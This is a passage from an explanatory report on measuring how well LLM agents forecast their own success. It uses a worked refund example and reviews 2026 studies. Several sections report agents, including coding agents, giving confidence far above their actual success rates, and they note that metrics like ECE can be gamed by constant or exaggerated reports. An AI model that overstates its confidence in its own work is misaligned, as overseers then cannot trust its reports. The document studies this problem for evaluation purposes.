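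Some runs will have no usable report. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) counted each missing report as 50%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the untrained model gave a usable report in only 8% of samples, so nearly all its scores were the default 50%. In ALFWorld, leaving out the missing reports raised the model's score for ranking successes above failures from 0.52 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. The manager should state how many reports are missing and give the results with and without them.

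Abandoned runs matter even more, because they are mostly failures. Lin and colleagues had 12 runs out of 300 in which the agent never answered the question, and counted them as failures. If the retailer's agent reports 90% confidence on 60 refunds, of which 40 succeed, 10 fail and 10 time out, its success rate is 67% if the time-outs count as failures and 80% if they are left out. The same bias can arise if staff stop runs with low reported confidence, because nobody learns how those runs would have ended. During the check, the agent should finish every run, preferably on a copy of the database.

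### One hundred refunds

Suppose the manager now has 100 runs on different claims, and the agent used only three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Runs | Successes | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 5 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | +0.16 |

A reliability diagram plots these results, with stated confidence on the horizontal axis and measured success rate on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated agent's points lie on the diagonal. All three points here lie below it, so the agent is overconfident at every confidence level, most of all at the lowest.

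Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average size of the gap, ignoring its sign, with each group weighted by its share of the runs:

ECE = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.16

The calibration score that Rabanser and colleagues use is 1 minus ECE, so this agent would score 0.84.

If the agent had said 0.6 every time, its ECE would have been 0, but its reports would have had no discrimination. The overconfident agent is more useful to the manager because the runs it rates 0.9 succeed more often than the runs it rates 0.5.

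### The Brier score

Glenn Brier proposed a score for weather forecasts in 1950 that depends on both properties. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A failure at 0.9 costs 0.81, while a success at 0.9 costs only 0.01. For the 100 refunds:

- at 0.9: 40 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81 = 8.5
- at 0.7: 15 × 0.09 + 15 × 0.49 = 8.7
- at 0.5: 20 × 0.25 = 5.0

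The total is 22.2, so the Brier score is 0.222. Lower is better, and always saying 0.6 would give 0.24.

In 1973 Allan Murphy split the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the weighted average of the squared gaps between stated confidence and success rate, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Here it is 0.5 × 0.10² + 0.3 × 0.20² + 0.2 × 0.25² = 0.0295.

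Resolution measures how far the groups' success rates differ from the overall rate of 0.6, and higher values are better. Here it is 0.5 × 0.20² + 0.3 × 0.10² + 0.2 × 0.35² = 0.0475.

Uncertainty depends only on the overall success rate. It is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

Together they give 0.0295 − 0.0475 + 0.24 = 0.222. The agent gains 0.0475 by sorting the runs and loses 0.0295 by exaggerating, so it does only slightly better than the constant forecast. The split is exact only if every run in a group has the same stated confidence.

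The uncertainty term makes it risky to compare Brier scores between different kinds of work. An agent that succeeds on 95% of order queries and always reports 95% has a Brier score of 0.0475, far better than 0.222, although its reports don't distinguish successful runs from failed ones. Rabanser and colleagues use 1 minus the Brier score as their overall score for stated confidence. On that measure, an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks would score 0.84 just by reporting 80% every time, though it would have to know its success rate in advance.

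### Why the score rewards honest reports

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probability. Let p be the true probability of success and c the report. The average Brier penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The agent can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when c equals p. If a refund has a 70% chance of success, reporting 0.7 gives an average squared error of 0.21, and reporting 1.0 gives 0.30.

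A penalty equal to the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the result isn't proper. For the same refund, an honest 0.7 would receive an average penalty of 0.42, and an exaggerated 1.0 only 0.30. A retailer that chose vendors by this rule would favour exaggeration. Vendors can also game ECE, because reporting the overall success rate every time can earn a perfect score.

The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the actual outcome, so a single failure at 100% confidence gives an infinite penalty. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, so it is easier to use with agents that sometimes report 100%.

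It's less clear how much the choice of rule matters when developers train agents to report confidence. Hathidara compared six kinds of reward on WebShop, including one based on the plain difference, and found no statistically clear difference in how well the trained agents' reports ranked successes above failures. But the comparison measured only ranking, so the plain difference may still have produced exaggerated reports.

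### Ranking successes above failures

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and an uninformative ranking scores 0.5.

Pairing each of the 60 successes with each of the 40 failures gives 2,400 pairs. The success has the higher stated confidence in 1,425 pairs, the two are tied in 700, and the failure has the higher stated confidence in 275. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (1,425 + 350) / 2,400 = 0.74.

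If ties earned no credit, the result would be 1,425 / 2,400 = 0.59. Rabanser and colleagues print a formula that counts only pairs in which the success has the higher report, so it matches the usual AUROC only when there are no ties. Agents can produce many ties. In one of Hathidara's tests, an untrained agent reported exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks. The usual formula gives those reports a score of 0.5, but the version without credit for ties gives them 0, the same as a perfectly reversed ranking. Anyone comparing published AUROC figures should check how ties were counted.

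A risk–coverage curve shows how useful the confidence ranking is in practice. Coverage is the share of runs that the manager accepts without checking, starting with the most confident, and risk is the share of those accepted runs that fail.

| Accept reports of | Coverage | Risk | Failures left for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 only | 50% | 20% | 30 of 40 |
| 0.7 or more | 80% | 31% | 15 of 40 |
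| 0.5 or more | 100% | 40% | None |

If she has time to check half the refunds, she finds 30 of the 40 failures by checking those with confidence below 0.9, compared with about 20 by picking at random. For an agent that always says 0.6, the risk is 40% whatever cutoff she chooses. Every failure counts equally in the curve, so it doesn't show whether the ten failures she accepts are for 10 euros or 400.

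### How much could be chance?

When the agent states 0.9 confidence, its success rate of 0.80 has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 0.057. The gap of 0.10 is within two standard errors, so the manager can't be sure that the agent is overconfident at this level. The result is borderline, though, because an agent with a true success rate of 90% would fail on ten or more of 50 runs only about one time in 40.

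All the runs together give stronger evidence. The average stated confidence is 0.76 and the success rate is 0.60, a gap of 0.16. The gap's standard error is about 0.044, so chance alone would rarely produce it. The AUROC is 0.74, with a 95% interval from about 0.65 to 0.83.

Random gaps in either direction add to ECE, so even a perfectly calibrated agent that gave the same 100 reports would have an average ECE of about 0.05. If its reports were spread evenly across ten levels from 0 to 1, with ten runs at each, the average would be about 0.10. To estimate this baseline, the manager can keep the reports, simulate a success or failure for each run using its stated probability of success, calculate ECE, and repeat the simulation a few thousand times. Only an ECE well above the simulated values is evidence of poor calibration.

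### The choice of bins

Many agents state more than three different confidence levels, so the tester has to group similar levels into bins. The choice of bins would make no difference for these 100 refunds, because the agent is overconfident in every group and merging groups leaves the ECE at 0.16.

The choice of bins affects expected calibration error (ECE) when a bin mixes overconfident and underconfident reports. For example, an agent might report 0.82 confidence on 50 runs, of which 46 succeed, and 0.88 on another 50, of which 39 succeed. With one bin from 0.8 to 0.9, the average report and the success rate are both 0.85, so ECE is 0. With the bin split at 0.85, each half has a gap of 0.10, so ECE is 0.10.

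Lin and colleagues warn that choices in calculating expected calibration error (ECE), such as whether bins have equal widths or equal numbers of runs, can change which of two methods looks better calibrated. If an agent rarely reports less than 80% confidence, nearly all its runs fall into the top two of ten equal-width bins. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that act as judges, uses the Brier and logarithmic scores as its main measures and ECE only as a secondary one. A buyer who has only an ECE figure should at least ask how the bins were defined and how many runs each contains.

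### Many reports from one run

If the agent reports its confidence at each of ten steps, 100 runs produce 1,000 reports but only 100 outcomes. Reports from the same run form a cluster, just as repeated runs of the same task do, so a bootstrap should resample whole runs. Treating the 500 reports at 0.9 as independent would shrink the standard error from 0.057 to 0.018 and make the gap of 0.10 look certain.

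Long runs also contribute more reports, and agents often take longest on tasks they fail. Hathidara's untrained agent succeeded on 20% of its ALFWorld attempts, but only about 6% of the steps belonged to successful attempts. If the agent reported 20% confidence at every step, its confidence would match its success rate when each attempt counts equally, but would be about 14 points too high when each step counts equally. Lin and colleagues suggest giving results both with every report weighted equally and with every run weighted equally.

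### Errors that cancel

The agent that reported 90% on every contact was perfectly calibrated overall but 50 points too confident on disputed refunds. The manager can detect this by calculating the signed gap (stated confidence minus success rate) for each task class. Signed gaps need fewer runs than ECE because their random errors average out. She should still report the gap for a small class, along with the number of runs.

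Errors at different steps of a run can also cancel when the steps are combined. When Lin and colleagues had an agent answer 300 questions by searching a collection of documents, its forecasts were 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Only 15 runs lasted six steps, so the second figure is rough, but the shift from underconfidence to overconfidence appeared in every bootstrap resample. The combined ECE over all steps was 0.125, which doesn't accurately describe the early or late forecasts. Anyone using the forecasts to stop bad runs needs to check calibration separately for the steps where they might intervene.

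### Easy tasks and short runs

An agent can achieve a good AUROC by recognising which claims are hard, even if it can't recognise when a particular run is going wrong. Suppose it attempts two claims ten times each. It always reports 0.9 on the cracked kettle and succeeds nine times, and always reports 0.3 on a gift-card refund and succeeds three times. AUROC is 0.81 over all 20 runs but 0.5 within either claim, because the agent reports the same confidence for good and bad runs of that claim.

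Hathidara separates these abilities with different versions of AUROC:

- Between-task AUROC replaces each report with the agent's average report for that task, so only differences between tasks count.
- Within-task AUROC compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, then averages over all tasks that have both.
- Depth-matched AUROC also requires the two reports to come from the same step number.

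Over the first three steps in ALFWorld, the untrained agent scored 0.83 between tasks and 0.61 within them. Training it to forecast outcomes raised the ordinary AUROC from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the reward. The within-task score showed no clear gain, but only about 20 tasks had both successes and failures to compare. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from recognising hard tasks earlier.

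The manager needs between-task discrimination to decide which claims a person should handle, and within-task discrimination to stop a failing run or choose the best of several attempts. Even when assigning claims, she should check whether the agent's stated confidence adds to what she already knows. If the agent reports 0.9 confidence for plain refunds and 0.5 for disputed ones, she could do as well by looking at the type of claim. She can test for this by calculating AUROC within each task class.

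Run length is another hidden predictor. Over all steps in ALFWorld, Hathidara's untrained agent had an AUROC of 0.74. A rule that ignored the agent's reports and ranked earlier steps above later ones scored 0.82, because most late steps belonged to failing runs. Over the first three steps, the rule fell to 0.50 while the agent scored 0.69, so the agent's early reports contained information beyond the step number.

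A fair comparison uses only information available when the prediction is made. In the question-answering test by Lin and colleagues, 77% of runs that ended after three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. A predictor that used the final length scored 0.65, while one that used only the steps so far scored 0.56. A person watching a live run couldn't use the first predictor because they wouldn't yet know when the run will end.

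### Correcting the reports with past results

The manager can correct for an agent's overconfidence without changing the agent, by learning from past runs how often it was right at each level of stated confidence. This is called recalibration, and there are two common methods.

Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two parameters. If c is the stated confidence and q the corrected one,

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a + b ln(c / (1 − c))

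For the 100 refunds, the best fit is a = −1.01 and b = 1.10. This lowers a stated confidence of 0.9 to 0.80, 0.7 to 0.48 and 0.5 to 0.27.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher stated confidence never means a lower chance of success. It starts with the measured success rate at each confidence level. If a higher level has a lower rate than the one below, it merges the two and gives both their combined rate. For example, if only 6 of the 30 runs at 0.7 had succeeded, their 20% success rate would have been below the 25% at 0.5, and both levels would have received the combined rate of 11 out of 50, or 22%. In the actual data, the success rates already rise with confidence, so 0.9 becomes 0.80, 0.7 becomes 0.50 and 0.5 becomes 0.25.

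After the isotonic correction, ECE on these runs is 0, and the Brier score falls from 0.222 to 0.1925 because the reliability term is now zero. AUROC is still 0.74 because the order of the runs hasn't changed. The correction was fitted to these 100 runs, so the manager should test it on later ones. An interval for the corrected reports should include the uncertainty in the fit. When Lin and colleagues refitted the correction in every bootstrap resample, the interval for its calibration error roughly doubled in width.

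Recalibration cannot create discrimination, because isotonic regression can merge confidence levels but never reverse them, and Platt scaling preserves their order whenever b is positive. Lin and colleagues report an extreme example from ALFWorld, in which an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B gave confidence reports that ranked its runs worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.29. Isotonic regression cut the ECE from 0.65 to below 0.001 by making the reports almost constant, but AUROC rose only to 0.50, and the Brier score was the same as always reporting the average success rate. Reversing the order of the original reports would have raised AUROC to 0.71, but a manager would need strong evidence that the inverse relationship would persist before relying on it.

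Recalibration doesn't always need much data. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on language models answering maths questions and found that isotonic regression often worked with as few as 50 examples. On Lin and colleagues' question-answering runs, fitting the correction to 25 graded runs improved calibration in about three-quarters of trials, and fitting it to 200 improved it in almost all of them. Adding graded runs did not make the ranking better than that of the original confidence reports.

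A single correction also can't remove errors that depend on something other than the stated confidence. On those question-answering runs, isotonic regression reduced the combined ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the overconfidence at late steps almost unchanged. The manager may need separate corrections for early and late reports, as she may for plain and disputed refunds.

### When the work changes

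A correction fitted to one mix of tasks can be wrong for another. Suppose 40 of the 50 refunds at 0.9 were plain, of which 36 succeeded, and 10 were disputed, of which 4 succeeded. Overall, 80% succeeded, so the correction turns 0.9 into 0.80. If disputes make up half of the refunds at 0.9 in January, and the agent's success rate on each kind of refund stays the same, the overall success rate at that level is (0.90 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.65, and the corrected report is 15 points too high.

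This is a case of covariate shift, where the mix of cases changes but the chance of success for each type stays the same. The manager can reweight past runs to match January's mix, as she did for the overall success rate, or fit a separate correction for each type. Both remedies require enough past runs of each type, so neither helps with a type of claim that is new in January.

Label shift is a different assumption: the overall success rate changes, but successful runs still have the same spread of reports as before, and so do failed ones. The correction multiplies the odds at each level by the new overall odds divided by the old. If the overall success rate falls from 60% to 40%, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.67, a factor of 0.44. For runs reported at 0.9, the odds of success fall from 4 to 1.78, so the corrected confidence drops from 0.80 to 0.64. To use this correction, the manager needs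 an estimate of the new success rate and a reason to think the assumption holds.

Tests on maths questions show that an old correction can be unreliable. Ma and colleagues found that corrections often transferred well from one dataset or model to another, but not in the reverse direction. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a fitted method that was well calibrated on the kind of question it was fitted on, but did worse than the model's raw token probabilities on a different set of maths questions.

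*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) is more optimistic, and reports that its method works across tasks and domains without retraining. The method uses features of the entire run, not just one stated figure, so it can improve discrimination as well as calibration and may depend less on patterns specific to one dataset. A retailer would still have to test it on refunds before trusting the claim there.

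A change of model can matter as much as a change of tasks. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) examined a program that uses a coding agent's first steps to predict how the run will end. Cao trained the program on some agents and applied it to others, ten in all. For most pairs of new agents, its calibration differed by only a few points. But its forecasts of success for GPT-5 mini were about 14 points too high, and its forecasts of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 were about 11 points too high. Different overall success rates don't explain these two errors, because they remained after a correction that used each agent's true success rate. A second benchmark didn't confirm the errors, so they may be specific to the first.

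The retailer can't know in advance whether its next model will be one of the exceptions. If the new model's true success rate at a corrected confidence of 0.80 differs from 80% by 14 points, grading about 64 runs at that level would give the manager an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

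## How agents are asked for their confidence and how accurate they are

The retailer's manager can get a confidence figure for a refund by asking the agent for a number, checking whether repeated runs agree, or having another model review the result. These methods differ in cost and in what they can detect.

### Five sources of a confidence figure

| Source | How it works on a refund | What it requires |
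|---|---|---|
| Stated figure | The prompt asks the agent for a number from 0 to 100 | A line of extra output |
| Agreement between runs | The agent handles five copies of the claim, and the share that end the same way is the confidence | Five times the cost, and a copy of the database |
| Token probabilities | Software averages the probabilities that the model gave to the words it produced | Access to those probabilities, which many commercial services withhold |
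| Review | A second agent reads the claim and the proposed refund, then gives a number | Another run, sometimes a long one |
| Trained predictor | A small program compares the run with past runs whose results are known | Graded runs, and often token probabilities |

Asking an agent to state its confidence as a number takes the least effort, but the way developers train models can distort that number. Lin and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, while further training on human preferences could make them more overconfident.

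Comparing runs doesn't reveal mistakes that the agent makes every time. If it always misreads the rule on gift cards, all five runs will agree on the wrong refund. The manager also has to decide which results count as the same. Lin and colleagues point out that two sentences match if they have the same meaning, but two actions match only if they have the same consequences. "We've refunded you" and "Your refund has gone through" are the same reply, but 40 euros on a card and a 40-euro voucher are different refunds.

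Token probabilities describe the model's choice of words, so a model that splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" looks uncertain even though both give the same answer. Still, Hathidara found that in recorded runs of a small untrained model, token probabilities predicted success better than the model's stated confidence in all three test environments.

A single confidence figure can also obscure why an agent is unsure. An agent may report 50% on "sort out my last order" because the job is hard or because it doesn't know what the customer wants, and it should ask the customer only in the second case. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents report separately on their confidence in their next action and on whether the request was complete. If an agent reported that something was missing, it had to ask. In the tests, half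 the requests lacked a detail, such as the colour of a product or where to put a mug.

Averaged over five models, the separate report made agents better at asking for clarification when they should, but the results depended heavily on the task. On household chores, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on 48% of the incomplete requests, and 94% of its questions were about incomplete requests. On shopping tasks, it asked about only 11% of the incomplete requests, and 27% of its questions were about incomplete requests. This is worse than asking at random, since half the requests were incomplete.

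### Before, during or after the run

Before the run, a forecast can help the manager decide who should handle a claim. During the run, it can help her decide when to step in, and afterwards, whether to check the result. Later forecasts leave less time to act, and a warning about a wrong refund is most useful before the payment goes out.

The chance of failure alone doesn't show whether intervening would help. Lin and colleagues describe two runs that are equally likely to fail, only one of which could still be saved by asking the user a quick question. They suggest that a monitor should estimate how much an intervention would improve the outcome, though researchers have no standard way to measure this yet.

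Asking for forecasts during a run may also distract the agent from its work. Matsnev compared three set-ups. In the first, the agent reported its confidence at every step. The second also kept the earlier reports in the agent's history, and the third also asked whether the request was complete. Average success was 28.6%, 27.8% and 27.0% respectively. With about 2,500 runs per set-up, differences this small could be chance. Success fell more on REAL, a set of tasks on simulated websites, from 32.1% to 19.2%. The manager can test for distraction by running the same claims with and without the request for a forecast.

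### Why confidence in steps does not give confidence in the run

Suppose a refund takes 20 steps and the agent gets each step right 98% of the time. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. Without independence, it could be anywhere from 60% to 98%. It is 98% if the same 2% of runs contain all the failures, for example because one wrong customer number spoils every step. It is 60% if no run has more than one failed step, because 40% of runs (20 × 2%) then contain a failure.

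For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their results. For the earlier refund with two steps at 50%, a shared cause can therefore give a joint success rate anywhere from 0% (ρ = −1) to 50% (ρ = 1). An agent's early mistakes often lead to later ones, so ρ is usually positive and multiplying gives too low a figure.

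Multiplication works if each factor is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. In the case of the wrong customer number, the factors are 0.98 for the first step and 1 for the other 19. Those conditional chances can't be calculated from the separate success rate of each step.

The product rule also assumes that one failed step ruins the run, which isn't true of an agent that repairs its errors. If the agent in the independent case fixes half its failed steps, only 1% of steps remain failed, and the run succeeds 82% of the time. If it fixes nine in ten, the run succeeds 96% of the time.

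A step can also look right but cause the run to fail. For example, the agent might open an older order for the same kettle, then calculate and pay the refund for that order without another error. A tester could avoid this by counting a step as successful only if the run can still end correctly, but the tester would then have to know whether it can, which is what the forecast was supposed to predict.

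Multiplied confidence can look impressive for the wrong reason. In Matsnev's tests of GPT-5.1 on ALFWorld, the simulated household chores, the product of the step figures ranked successful runs above failed ones with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96. Matsnev then replaced the agent's figures with random numbers, and the AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.94. Failed runs on ALFWorld tend to be longer, and multiplying more numbers below 1 gives a smaller product, so the score mostly measured length. (The paper's formula is a geometric mean, which would remove most of this effect, so the test appears to have used the plain product.)

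### Coding agents that expected to succeed

Kaddour and colleagues tested whole-run forecasts on 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, where a fix averages 107 lines across about four files. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. For each attempt, a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read files and search the code but couldn't run anything. It made its estimate under four conditions:

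- before the run, from the task description and the existing code
- during the run, from the actions so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps
- after the run, from the finished code change
- after the run again, but with instructions to look for bugs first

The table shows the average estimates before and after the run, with AUROC in brackets.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
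|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| Estimate after | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| Estimate after looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

Every estimate in the table is far too high. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed runs were 70% or more, while only 11% of the estimates for successful runs were below 30%. Kaddour and colleagues cite similar findings by Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), who asked language models to predict their success on coding tasks and found that every model was overconfident.

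Some of the gap probably comes from the benchmark. OpenAI's panels of engineers later judged 34% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks broken, and a test that rejects correct code makes an agent look overconfident. If the same share of these 100 tasks was broken, and the agents solved all of the broken tasks correctly but the tests rejected every solution, the true success rates would be 69% for GPT, 56% for Gemini and 61% for Claude. The estimates after the run would then be exactly right for Claude, 4 points too high for GPT and 21 points too high for Gemini. That extreme case is unlikely because some broken tasks have tests that are too easy to pass, so the overconfidence is probably real for all three models but smaller than the table suggests.

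### Weak ranking and uninformative doubt

The estimates also did little to separate good code from bad. The 95% intervals for AUROC are wide because each model had only 22 to 35 successes. For GPT, the interval was 0.50 to 0.75 before the run and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Faulty tests may also have lowered AUROC by mislabelling some correct code as a failure.

For all three models, the estimate made before the run ranked the attempts slightly better than the standard estimate made after it, even though the later one was based on more information. None of the differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch may distract the reviewer from what makes the task hard. In one case, the agent had to add support for a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. The estimate before the run was 45%, because the agent might not know the setting's exact name. After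 reading a tidy-looking patch, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

Confidence usually fell during a run. Between the one-quarter and three-quarter points, the average estimate went from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. Confidence also fell in successful runs, so a fall was not a reliable sign that an agent had noticed its mistakes. The average for successful runs stayed within 5 points of the average for failed runs throughout. Claude's estimates fell by 46 points in successful runs and 38 in failed ones, so stopping the runs with the steepest falls would have stopped a slightly larger share of the successful runs than of the failed ones.

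Gemini's results were more encouraging, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 halfway through. With only 22 successes, that rise could be chance.

### What asking for bugs adds

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence for all three models. In one task, a patch meant to show a new identifier in a library website's search results failed. The standard reviewer saw a sensible one-line change and put the patch's chance of working at 85%. The bug-hunting reviewer put it at 25% after finding that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out.

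When most runs fail, a prompt that makes a reviewer more pessimistic about everything will improve calibration. To check for this, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell for good patches and for bad ones.

| Model | Fall for successful patches | Fall for failed patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

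GPT's reviewer lowered its estimates equally for both. The bug hunt cut its ECE from 0.42 to 0.30, but Platt scaling of the standard estimates cut it to 0.01. Rescaling could therefore provide all of the improvement without a second prompt. However, the original estimates barely separated correct patches from incorrect ones, so the rescaled estimates must lie close to GPT's average success rate and would hardly help anyone choose which patches to check.

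Gemini's and Claude's confidence fell more on failed patches, which suggests that the bug hunt found real problems, something rescaling can't do. But the evidence is weak (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude). The bug hunt also cost 52 cents per patch, compared with 23 cents for the standard review. The retailer could try it on refunds where a mistake would cost far more than that.

Bringing in other models didn't solve the problem either. Before the run, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, but they were right in only 13% of those cases. After the bug hunt, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right in 38% of those cases. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT was less confident in Gemini's patches than in its own, but Gemini was more confident in GPT's patches than in its own. Both were overconfident about both sets. Agreement among several models isn't necessarily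 independent confirmation, because they may all accept the same wrong answer.

### Does a higher success rate explain better calibration?

Rabanser and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about calibration. They asked each agent to rate its confidence when it finished a task, and found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models and was particularly good in Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Both studies included Claude Opus 4.5, so a difference in models can't be the only reason their findings differ.

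Differences in success rate may explain much of the contrast. An agent that always reports 80% confidence looks badly overconfident if it succeeds on 27% of tasks and perfectly calibrated if it succeeds on 80%. Across the 15 agents on Princeton's leaderboard, success rate has a correlation of 0.91 with the calibration score and only 0.53 with AUROC.

The next table compares each of seven of the agents with an imaginary one that has the same success rate but always reports 80% confidence. The last column is an upper limit, because the leaderboard averages two benchmarks and the imaginary agent's errors on each could be larger than the average suggests.

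| Success rate | Measured calibration score | Most that "always 80%" could score |
|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 27.9% | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 46.7% | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 49.9% | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 52.8% | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 74.6% | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 80.0% | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last two columns differ by about 0.07 on average across all 15 agents, so a fixed habit would reproduce most of the improvement in calibration even if no agent had become better at judging its own work. On GAIA, calibration also got modestly worse as tasks got harder, as it would with a fixed habit.

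Success rate doesn't fully explain calibration. The agent that succeeds on 46.7% of tasks has a calibration score of 0.77, while the one that succeeds on 52.8% has a score of 0.61. The less accurate agent must be reporting confidence figures that better match how often it succeeds.

The most accurate agent shows why the calibration score isn't enough. It scores 0.80 for calibration, 0.81 on the Brier measure (where 1 is best) and 0.54 for AUROC. It would have scored almost the same (0.80, 0.80 and 0.50) by reporting 100% confidence every time. A manager could rely on this agent's high success rate, but she could learn almost nothing from its confidence reports about which runs had failed.

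A tougher test compares an agent's reported confidence with a constant forecast of its own average success rate. Only three of the 15 agents have a better (lower) Brier score than the constant forecast, by 0.01 to 0.03. These three succeed on 67% to 75% of tasks and have AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.75, so their reports contain useful information. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, every model failed this test under every condition with a published Brier score. GPT's best score was 0.31, while always reporting 35% would have given 0.23.

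### Reports at checkpoints

Matsnev's reliability diagrams also show overconfidence. They cover GPT-5.1 in the same three set-ups on five sets of about 100 tasks each. In all 15 diagrams, the agent's confidence at the last step was higher than its success rate, and ECE ranged from 0.24 to 0.66.

These gaps are hard to interpret because the agent reported how likely its chosen action was to make progress, while the diagrams compare that probability with whether the whole run succeeded.

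Lin and colleagues avoided this mismatch by comparing whole-run forecasts with the final result. They collected forecasts at checkpoints during each run, using four models in three experiments with up to 50 steps. The agents' forecasts did not consistently beat a rule that used only the step number. Their main measure, trajectory-checkpoint ECE, is standard ECE calculated on the pooled forecasts from every checkpoint, so opposite errors at early and late steps can cancel.

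Calculating ECE for each step separately avoids this, but few runs reach the late steps, so chance inflates ECE there. Lin and colleagues therefore simulated a perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same number of runs at each step. Chance alone explained most of the apparent excess at the worst step. The retailer should run the same simulation before concluding that its agent is unreliable late in long disputes.

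### Predictors trained on past runs

A predictor trained on trajectories doesn't need the agent to judge its own work. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* describes one that turns the token probabilities from a run into 48 features, including how confidence changes from step to step, how much it fluctuates within a step, its level at the first and last steps, and the length of the run. A logistic regression then combines the features into a probability of success.

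Compared with using the agent's stated confidence, this raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.71 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and cut ECE from 0.45 to 0.10. On simpler factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.75. The agents could use tools, but most of the tests were question-answering benchmarks, and the models included GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which are now old.

The predictor worked best on tasks like those it was trained on. After training on simple factual questions, it did about as well on a similar set as a predictor trained on that set, but on GPQA its ECE was 0.30 or more. Another version was trained on multiple-choice questions and tested on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Its ECE was about 0.5, compared with 0.03 for a predictor trained on that exam, yet both had an AUROC of 0.64. The transferred predictor's ranking was just as good, but its probabilities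 were far too high or too low. The retailer might therefore be able to keep a transferred predictor's ranking and correct its probabilities with a small number of graded refunds.

The most ambitious version was trained on seven benchmarks and then predicted results on GAIA without further training. It had a better ECE than a predictor trained on GAIA itself (0.12 compared with 0.14), but a worse AUROC (0.65 compared with 0.69). Its Brier score of 0.245 was only slightly better than the 0.25 obtained by reporting 50% every time, so it would be of little use for choosing which runs to check.

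### Training agents to forecast their results

Hathidara trained the agent itself to give better forecasts. The agent, built on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, reported at every step how likely it was to complete the task. It attempted each task six times during training. Each report earned a reward based on the Brier score, so reporting high confidence increased the reward only if the attempt succeeded. The agent also earned a reward for completing the task. A control agent had the same training without the reward for accurate confidence, and learned only to give its reports in the right format.

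On ALFWorld, four versions of the training cut ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the control didn't improve. But much of the improvement came from learning that success was rare. Average stated confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only about 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts.

The training also made confidence better at distinguishing successful attempts from failed ones. Before training, 49% of the most confident 10% of early reports came from successful attempts. Afterwards, 56% to 66% did. The task success rate stayed at about 20%.

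The improvement in recognising hard tasks was already present at the first step, before the agent had seen the result of any action, where AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. When Hathidara compared only attempts at the same task, the first confidence report was still no better than chance.

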